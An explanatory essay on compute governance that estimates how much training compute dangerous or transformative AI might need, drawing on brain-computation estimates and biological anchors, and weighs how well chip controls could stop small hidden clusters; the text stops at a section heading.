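# How much compute dangerous AI needs, and what that means for controlling AI through chips

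## Why the compute needed decides how much chip controls can do

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". Governments already do some of this. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and several countries pay for public data centres to give their researchers access to chips. Some researchers want to go further and use control over chips to stop anyone from building AI that could cause a catastrophe.

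Whether chip controls could work depends on how many chips it takes to build a catastrophic system, which nobody knows precisely. If it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a government can find the builders by finding the chips, but it probably can't if a few hundred are enough.

### How developers spend computation

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a vast body of text and predicts each next word fragment, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch of predictions. Post-training then makes this text predictor useful. At the AI company Anthropic, the main ingredient of post-training is reinforcement learning, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as the stage that teaches a model to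 solve science problems, write code and act as a harmless assistant. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular product gives a great many answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

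FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the speed at which chips perform these steps. A slow cluster of chips can reach the same total FLOP as a fast one if it runs for long enough.

Regulators care about training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Their ability to predict text improves smoothly enough to forecast, though individual abilities are harder to forecast and sometimes appear abruptly. Developers have acted on this, and the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over the thirteen years to 2023, doubling about every six months. The computation that a dollar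 buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips, which are hard to hide in large numbers.

### What makes chips governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why chips are a good way for governments to control AI. It argues that they are because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

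Large chip clusters are detectable because of their bulk. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip the field uses as its yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user by disconnecting it, and nobody else can use the capacity that one person is using. Once an algorithm is published, nobody can cut off its users, and any number of people can use it at once. The US government found this in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are quantifiable because inspectors can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good measure of research talent.

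TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about a quarter.

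Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and other co-authors, calls it healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers. But readers don't need to trust the authors much to accept the four properties, since anyone can check who makes the chips and how much power they draw. How far the properties hold for a small cluster still needs checking.

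### From chips to FLOP

One formula connects hardware to training compute:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats memory speed and the bandwidth between chips as limits to consider alongside FLOP/s.

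An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation it delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them deliver 10^19. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes them 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A run a tenth the size needs a tenth of the chips to finish in the same time. The table adds each cluster's power draw, based on the 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server that Sastry and colleagues use. It also gives each cluster's share of the world stock that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January 2026.

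| Training run | H100s running for 116 days | Power for the servers alone | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 25,000 | 32 megawatts | 1 in 600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,500 | 3.2 megawatts | 1 in 6,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 250 | 0.32 megawatts | 1 in 60,000 |

These figures are less precise than they look. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% utilisation, which would lengthen the 116 days to about 154, while training in 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the run by roughly doubling the speed of an H100. A small operator can do somewhat more by training for longer, but 250 chips running for a full year reach only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would take about 32 years to reach 10^26.

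The formula also covers only the run that produces the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research, and comparatively little for final training runs. A developer therefore needs much more hardware than the formula gives if it has to work out the training method itself. A group working in secret with a small cluster would presumably use published methods, and so wouldn't need the extra hardware.

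### What happens to the four properties at 250 chips

A cluster of 250 H100s is about 32 servers. It draws roughly as much power as 250 American homes, while the cluster at the top of the table draws as much as 25,000. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hide even a large data centre underground or inside another industrial facility. Hiding 32 servers takes no special effort, and satellite images and electricity records would be little help to an inspector trying to find them.

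The concentrated supply chain becomes less useful for a different reason. TSMC and ASML remain bottlenecks for new chips, but controlling production doesn't affect the millions of chips already sold, and a buyer who needs one in 60,000 of them has many possible sellers. Export rules have also deliberately left gaming chips alone. Sastry and colleagues see no basic technical obstacle to training on many linked gaming processors, though they expect some loss of performance, perhaps too little to put off a determined actor. Monitoring data-centre AI chips is tolerable largely because they made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022. Monitoring gaming hardware as well would give up that advantage.

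Compute is still excludable and quantifiable in principle when dangerous AI needs only a small cluster. An authority can disconnect the cluster if it knows where it is, and it can count chips, but the count would have to be extremely precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the hardware OpenAI used at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a spread of more than 900,000. A regulator with a registry and a right of inspection would count far more precisely than outside analysts, but to notice 250 missing chips it would have to be thousands of times more precise than they are.

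Chip controls work best under three conditions that Sastry and colleagues describe: a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. All three are weakening. Better algorithms cut the operations needed, a dollar buys more operations each year, and new training methods that need less communication let developers split a run across several smaller sites. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that if algorithms keep improving at their current pace, that alone could make compute governance ineffective. It also suggests that limiting researchers' compute would not slow this improvement dramatically unless the limits were very tight.

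### The comparison that matters

Two quantities settle how much chip controls can do. One is the compute requirement, the least training compute with which a given capability can be reached using the methods known at the time. The other is the largest training run that someone could complete on uncontrolled compute, meaning chips whose use no authority monitors or can stop. These might be smuggled chips, chips in a country outside an agreement, or clusters too small for anyone to have to report. Dividing the first by the second gives the compute gap:

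compute gap = compute requirement ÷ largest run possible on uncontrolled compute

Suppose the largest uncontrolled cluster has 2,500 H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. A capability that takes 10^28 FLOP needs 1,000 times as much compute as the cluster can supply in that time. This gap shrinks over time. If the compute required falls k-fold each year and uncontrolled compute grows h-fold, the gap closes after log(gap) ÷ log(k × h) years. To illustrate with round numbers, if k = 3 and hidden hardware doesn't grow, a gap of 1,000 closes in a little over six years and a gap of 3 closes in one.

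In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in Kaplan's article that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that this figure includes post-training and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post's example is Plan A, a proposal that would let algorithmic progress become public because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. That safeguard looks weaker if frontier models need only 25,000 H100s for four months, about a seventieth of the hardware that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

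Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that how much chip controls can do depends on the compute that the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's stronger Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. These figures are guesses, but Nesov is right to focus on the compute that dangerous capabilities need. A low compute figure for frontier models is alarming only if models that strong are dangerous and 25,000 chips can escape notice, and hiding that many would be hard.

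### Far above, near, or below

If training a dangerous model takes far more compute than uncontrolled clusters can provide, say hundreds of times more, chip controls can prevent it. Nobody can train the model without a facility that the authorities know about, so the authorities can demand safety tests first or forbid the run. Sastry and colleagues also discuss stronger tools, such as chips that can only form fast connections with a limited number of other chips, or a digital "start switch" for large runs that several parties must agree to press. Ordinary computer users would hardly notice any of these controls. The weak point is theft or release of a finished model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can use the model without having to train it.

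When the two quantities are close, controls can delay and shape development but can't be counted on to prevent it. A factor of two in the number of smuggled chips, or one good algorithmic idea, may decide whether a hidden project succeeds. The natural response is to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists possible measures ranging from kill-switches on data-centre chips to limits on sales of consumer hardware, including personal computers. Monitoring or restricting computing at that scale would conflict with the first guardrail that Sastry and colleagues recommend, which is to leave small-scale computing alone to protect privacy and civil liberties. How much intrusion a few years of delay would justify depends on what people do with those years, and Sastry and colleagues have in mind using them to build defences.

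If dangerous AI needs so little compute that uncontrolled clusters can supply it, chip controls can't prevent it. Tighter limits don't help, because the dangerous work then uses about as much compute as ordinary work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) profiles the compute needed for several campaigns of societal harm and compares it with typical business and academic workloads. The compute for a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a limit low enough to stop such a campaign would stop the experiment too. Controls can still steer large amounts of compute to defenders and restrict how many copies of a model a hostile actor runs at once, though restricting copies does little against a danger that takes only one working copy.

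### One chip policy, several requirements

The compute that dangerous AI needs depends on which ability makes it dangerous. Transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, presumably needs broad competence across most intellectual work. A narrower ability, such as serious help with a biological weapon, may need far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and surpassed humans at it, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. On the assumptions above, 250 H100s could repeat a training run of that size in under twelve days. AlphaFold 2 is a scientific tool, not a weapon, but it shows how little compute specialised competence can take. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, allowed for this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences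 a thousand times lower than the general one.

Starting from an existing model further reduces the compute needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP, the bottom row of the table.

The same chip policy can therefore be strong against one danger and hopeless against another. It also matters whether a danger depends on absolute or relative capability, a distinction Heim and colleagues make. As long as larger training runs keep producing more capable models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers with enormous clusters, and governments can regulate those developers through their chips. That helps when the danger depends on whose AI is better, as when hackers and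 defenders both use it. But a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even if other models are more capable, and the compute needed to reach that level of ability falls every year.

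## How much computing the brain does and whether a small cluster could match it

The human brain is the only known system that can do everything a transformative AI would have to do. Working out how fast a computer must be to do the same work would give a speed that is enough for general intelligence, given the right program.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate that amount for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast advanced AI. He consulted more than thirty experts. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge exists to learn from. As many bricks as that bridge contains would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

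### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on a count of the signals that pass between brain cells. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse called a spike along its fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. Each arriving spike makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

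A simple model needs about one FLOP to work out the effect of each spike that arrives at a synapse. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also estimates the compute needed to determine when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^11 neurons need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range.

This range holds only if learning fits within the same budget and the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, add little. Carlsmith thinks learning probably does fit, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. Most of the experts with a view on the other signals agreed that they don't account for most of the computation, though Carlsmith warns that the people he interviewed may have favored low estimates. One group of researchers trained an artificial neural network to imitate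 a single neuron in detail, and scaling up their model could put the whole brain at 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and redundant, so a program may not have to model each one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range stronger than the reasons for going above it.

### Checks from vision, energy and communication

Another approach estimates the compute a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping pace with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith guesses that this kind of sorting takes 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that a program would need 100 times more compute to do it as well as people. That puts the brain at 10^15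 to 10^16 FLOP/s. In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), he calls these guesses "very made-up", and varying them gives answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Estimates of the brain's computing that scale up from the retina vary even more. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, estimated that this takes 10^9 calculations per second, and so arrived at a low figure for the brain. But the retina does more than that, and recent neural networks that predict its output may need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The factor for scaling from retina to brain also ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use.

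Physics gives a rough upper limit on how much computing the brain does. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must release whenever it erases a bit of information. Ordinary FLOP erase bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The limit isn't strict, because the brain may not compute through anything like FLOP. But the physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), expected this method to substantially overestimate the brain's computing, since a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to send one bit along its fibre.

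The last method estimates the brain's computing from communication within it. The research group AI Impacts, in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, counted how many connections the brain's signals cross each second, a measure engineers also use for supercomputers. Carlsmith reports that eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each crossing per second, which would put the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He didn't check this estimate, and it isn't independent of his own preferred method, because both start from the number of spikes reaching synapses.

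Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at less than 10%. Two and a half H100s running at 40% utilisation provide 10^15 FLOP/s.

### From running a brain to training one

That is the hardware for running a finished mind, and training needs much more. A person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to become a capable adult with some professional experience. If a program has to run at brain speed for as long as that to learn as much, its training compute is:

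10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used such a lifetime figure as one of several anchors for forecasting AI. One draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 250 H100s could do that much computing in about 116 days, because a computer doesn't have to learn at human speed. It could then run about 100 copies of the trained model at the speed of human thought.

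The lifetime figure is as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's computation per second used to calculate it. The table multiplies each estimate by 10^9 seconds and shows how long 250 H100s would take to do that much computation.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s to match a brain | FLOP for 30 years | Time on 250 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 | 28 hours to 32 years |
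| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^22 to 3 × 10^26 | 28 hours to 95 years |
| Retina, Moravec | 10^12 to 10^15 | 10^21 to 10^24 | 3 hours to 116 days |
| Retina, neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^25 to 10^29 | 3 to 32,000 years |
| Communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 3 to 95 years |
| Energy ceiling | 7 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^30 | 2 million years |

Suppose again that the largest uncontrolled cluster has 2,500 H100s and can perform 10^25 FLOP. If matching a human lifetime of brain computation takes 10^24 FLOP, the compute gap is a tenth, so the cluster has ten times what it needs. If it takes 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, the gap is ten and the cluster falls short. If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2026 would together need more than five years to match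 that lifetime.

### Byrnes and the gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks Carlsmith's central estimate is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human speed. By AGI he means a system that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allows three years of improvement after the method becomes widely known.

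Byrnes takes the lower values for synapses and firing rates, and one FLOP per arriving spike. He then argues that a sensible program wouldn't imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He later added the example of a near-perfect emulator of the Super Nintendo, a 3 megahertz games console. The emulator needed a 3 gigahertz PC, although rougher ones had run the same games at 25 megahertz.

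Byrnes guesses that running the brain's learning method directly would save a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he doesn't justify the number. He settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, which is about what an RTX 4090 can do. The saving may be smaller than his examples suggest, because Carlsmith's count already leaves out most of what happens inside a cell and so is much closer to the rough emulator than to the perfect one.

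Memory is the less certain half of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new estimate would not fit on the card, but Byrnes stood by his headline probabilities.

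On training, Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, but if brain-like AI has the human ratio, people could train it on the kind of hardware that runs it.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, to fall short of superintelligence and a different, brain-like kind of AI to replace them. He thinks this AI would reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that went into leading LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is about 2 × 10^22. Byrnes imagines researchers using something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 40% utilisation, ten H100s would need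 about two months, but nobody could find a cluster that small whether it ran for two weeks or two months.

Once the method is known, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, so he thinks it would be only marginally useful for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what they are running. He also sees little hope of intervening earlier, because the research consists of people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. Even if training turned out to be expensive, he argued in 2023, somebody would eventually leak the finished weights, and many people could afford to fine-tune them.

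### Cannell and the limits of physics

Jacob Cannell, a writer on LessWrong, also thinks brain-like AI could train on a modest cluster, but he puts the minimum far above one gaming card. In *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), he argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be on 10 watts. Every computing element must use enough energy per bit to keep random heat from flipping it, and wires use this energy along their whole length. He calculates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt and its synapses need about the same, so the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

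Cannell's hardware estimate depends on memory. A single GPU from 2021 was fast enough to run a network the size of the brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and they could then run 1,000 copies of it at once, because they can use each value they fetch from memory for every copy. If the copies pool what they learn, each needs only a thousandth of a 30-year upbringing, or 11 days. Cannell allows a month and about $1 million, provided that somebody first discovers the brain's remaining secrets. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second per GPU, a month on 1,000 GPUs comes to between 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 operations, close to the lifetime figure.

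*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes Cannell's physics. DaemonicSigil points out that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, and has to lose only Landauer's minimum, about a fiftieth of Cannell's figure for a reliable bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. The physicist Jess Riedel had already judged, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), that the brain is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit.

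This dispute hardly matters for chip controls, because it is about how much energy each operation takes, and a hidden project depends on how many operations it needs. Running 250 H100s for 116 days uses about 890,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $89,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is around 160 times the energy a brain uses in 30 years, but anyone who can afford the chips can afford the electricity.

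A limit on operations would matter much more, because if no algorithm could do the brain's work with far fewer steps, authorities would have to find clusters of several hundred chips but could leave gaming PCs alone. Cannell believes the brain's software is efficient too. His evidence is that the brain recognises images in close to the fewest possible steps, and that artificial networks keep arriving at similar solutions, though he calls this argument softer and less quantitative than the one about hardware. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader objected that brains and artificial networks might both be wasteful by orders of magnitude, which the comparison doesn't rule out.

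### What evolution supplied

Evolution gives a newborn its learning algorithm, the basic wiring of its brain and the drives that direct its attention. The lifetime figure excludes the evolutionary process that produced these. On this view, 30 years of experience is closer to fine-tuning than to a complete training run.

Byrnes replies that evolution can't have supplied much, because the human genome is small. The cortex, which he considers the main source of human intelligence, consists of about 100 million similar units that begin with more or less random connections. People invented computers and rockets with almost the same brain that their ancestors had on the African savannah, which suggests a general learning method rather than a store of inherited skills. He thinks a small team could find the settings that evolution chose by trial and error.

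The size of the genome limits how much a programmer would have to write down, but not how many attempts it would take to get it right. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observes that a guide of about 30 pages could convey much of how modern LLMs work, yet working it out took many years of research.

### Learning from little data

People learn from far less material than machines do. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words by old age. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, trained on around 100 billion, and Cannell judged from its progress that similar models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more words than a person to perform as well. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that LLMs have become much more efficient at learning from data since then, and credits recent progress largely to wider and better data. The gap is the best evidence that a better learning algorithm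 exists, because human brains already use one.

Some of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager seems to learn to drive in 30 hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes those hours as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. That weakens the case for a missing algorithm, but it doesn't raise the lifetime figure, which already includes those two decades. In Go, there may be no gap at all. Cannell calculates that DeepMind's AlphaZero program matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years, though it examined many more imagined positions per move than a human does.

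Learning from less data also doesn't necessarily take less compute. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one reader estimated that the language areas of the brain perform about 10^22 FLOP while they learn, against 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. By that estimate the brain uses 30 times less compute, a much smaller advantage than it has in data. The reader suspected that the brain does extra computation to get more out of each example. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, proposes a possible mechanism, in which the brain generalises well because it trains a vastly oversized network on a small, varied set of experiences. A developer who copied that method would need less data but might still need almost as many chips.

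### Whether FLOP is the right measure

Brains and GPUs work so differently that comparing them by counting arithmetic steps may mislead. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, while a GPU has to fetch every number from memory before using it. GPUs also reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, full blocks of numbers, but most possible connections in a brain don't exist and most neurons are silent at any moment. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem and assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy.

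The reader who compared the brain with GPT-3 argued that a GPU would waste so much computation on connections that don't exist that running a brain would take 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 gaming cards given the limits on memory speed. An engineer who works on AI chips estimated that 17 H100s could do the computation, but that storing a value for every synapse would take 68 terabytes, which would require 960 data-centre GPUs and cost perhaps $50 million. Byrnes replied to both that a programmer could replace whole groups of neurons with a few lines of code and wouldn't need to store a number for every synapse, but nobody can settle this without knowing what those groups do.

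Even if the high estimates of the brain's computing are right, a cluster of 1,000 chips could run the equivalent of a brain. The high estimates matter much more for training. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the equivalent of a 30-year upbringing takes about 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster that can do that much computing is hard to hide.

### The cost of finding the algorithm

Nobody knows how the brain learns. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith found no simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. He also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor. They could observe everything inside the chip but couldn't work out how it processes information.

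The compute requirement for human-level AI might become 10^24 FLOP after someone discovers the algorithm, but nobody knows when that will happen. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the discovery was probably 5 to 25 years away. AI may shorten the search, though he expected LLMs to be no more than a useful tool in it.

Finding the right algorithm could take far more compute than the final run. If researchers needed the equivalent of 1,000 lifetime runs to find it, they would use 10^27 FLOP, enough to occupy 25,000 H100s for more than three years. Byrnes expects them to need much less, because they can test ideas on toy models. He also thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, superintelligence will be at most about 30 person-years of work away.

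The commenter who brought up the 30-page guide finds this implausible. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient, and developers can compensate with more hardware, perhaps a thousand times more than a human lifetime of learning would take. The commenter expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

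If that is right, a government that monitors big clusters might catch the first system of this kind and keep the method from spreading. It would have to act before the developers publish the method or somebody steals it, because anyone who learns it would need only enough compute for the final run.

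## Training estimates from evolution, the genome and neural networks

Byrnes expects a small cluster to be enough because he expects somebody to discover how the brain learns. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra instead considers transformative AI built with the methods researchers had in 2020. She supposes that those researchers could use as many chips as they liked and had two to five years to experiment, then estimates how much compute they would need to train a single model whose copies would together be transformative.

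Nobody could measure the training compute directly, so Cotra made six estimates of it from biological quantities, which she calls anchors. She weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide. She wanted to forecast when a company could afford the training run, and she settled on about 2050. Chip controls depend on the compute estimate behind that forecast.

### Computation done by nature

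The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in about 30 years. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, to a median of 10^27 FLOP, because she doubts that the methods of 2020 could learn as much with so little compute. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. The factor also allows for the head start that evolution gives a newborn. Cotra later raises the median to 10^28 FLOP by giving less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford.

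The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, roughly 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects critics' arguments that this number is too low or too high. Some critics say that re-running evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings. Nuño Sempere estimated that this would add at least 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil calculated that an ideal computer could perform 10^45 FLOP with all the energy the Earth has received from the sun. Ahuja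 and Schmidt replaced the ideal computer's efficiency with that of a human body and got 2 × 10^40 FLOP, somewhat less than Cotra's estimate.

Other critics think evolution is a poor guide because its search was wasteful. Marius Hobbhahn would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Cotra herself points out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, less than the anchor assigns to one second of evolution. If evolution were a good guide, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

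This dispute makes little difference to chip controls. Even 2 × 10^40 FLOP is tens of trillions of times more than any developer has used, so if dangerous AI took that much, nobody could build it with or without controls. The weight given to the evolution anchor relative to lower estimates matters more.

### Brain-sized networks and horizon length

Cotra puts 65% of her weight on three anchors that start from the size of the brain. They ask what it would take to train an artificial neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. All three use the same formula:

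training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of training examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second. According to Epoch AI, a person reads three or four words in that time. Cotra estimates that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be less efficient. Based on the neural networks of 2020, a model that performs this much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

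Cotra's middle estimate is that a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many training examples. Her results imply around 10^14 examples for a brain-sized model.

Horizon length is how long a model must work, in subjective time, before the training program can measure whether a small change made it better or worse. A next-word prediction can be scored almost at once, so a model trained on that task has a horizon of about a second. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its quick reactions in combat made up for mediocre strategy. If a model could be scored only after finishing a research project, its horizon might be months.

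Every example lasts for one horizon, and the model computes the whole time, so doubling the horizon doubles the cost of training. With the figures above, each second of horizon costs:

10^16 FLOP per second × 10^14 examples = 10^30 FLOP

Cotra's short-horizon anchor covers 1 second to 17 minutes, with a middle value of 32 seconds. The medium range runs up to 12 days, with a middle value of about nine hours, and the long range runs up to 32 years, with a middle value of about one year. Her median estimates of training compute for the three are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP.

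She took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players need a few years. One way to close that gap is to train a model on learning itself. But it takes a long time to find out which of two models learns a difficult skill faster, and evolution needed roughly a generation for each such test.

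There may be shortcuts for training AI to do long tasks. People can score the steps of a task without waiting for the result, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can also split a long task into short ones. Some skills carry over from short tasks to longer ones without extra training, as when a model that has learned the rules of addition can add longer numbers than it has seen.

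How much these shortcuts help is mostly guesswork. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction of the training examples teach skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder teach skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. If the fraction is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reports that technical reviewers found this part of her analysis the most contentious.

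### The genome

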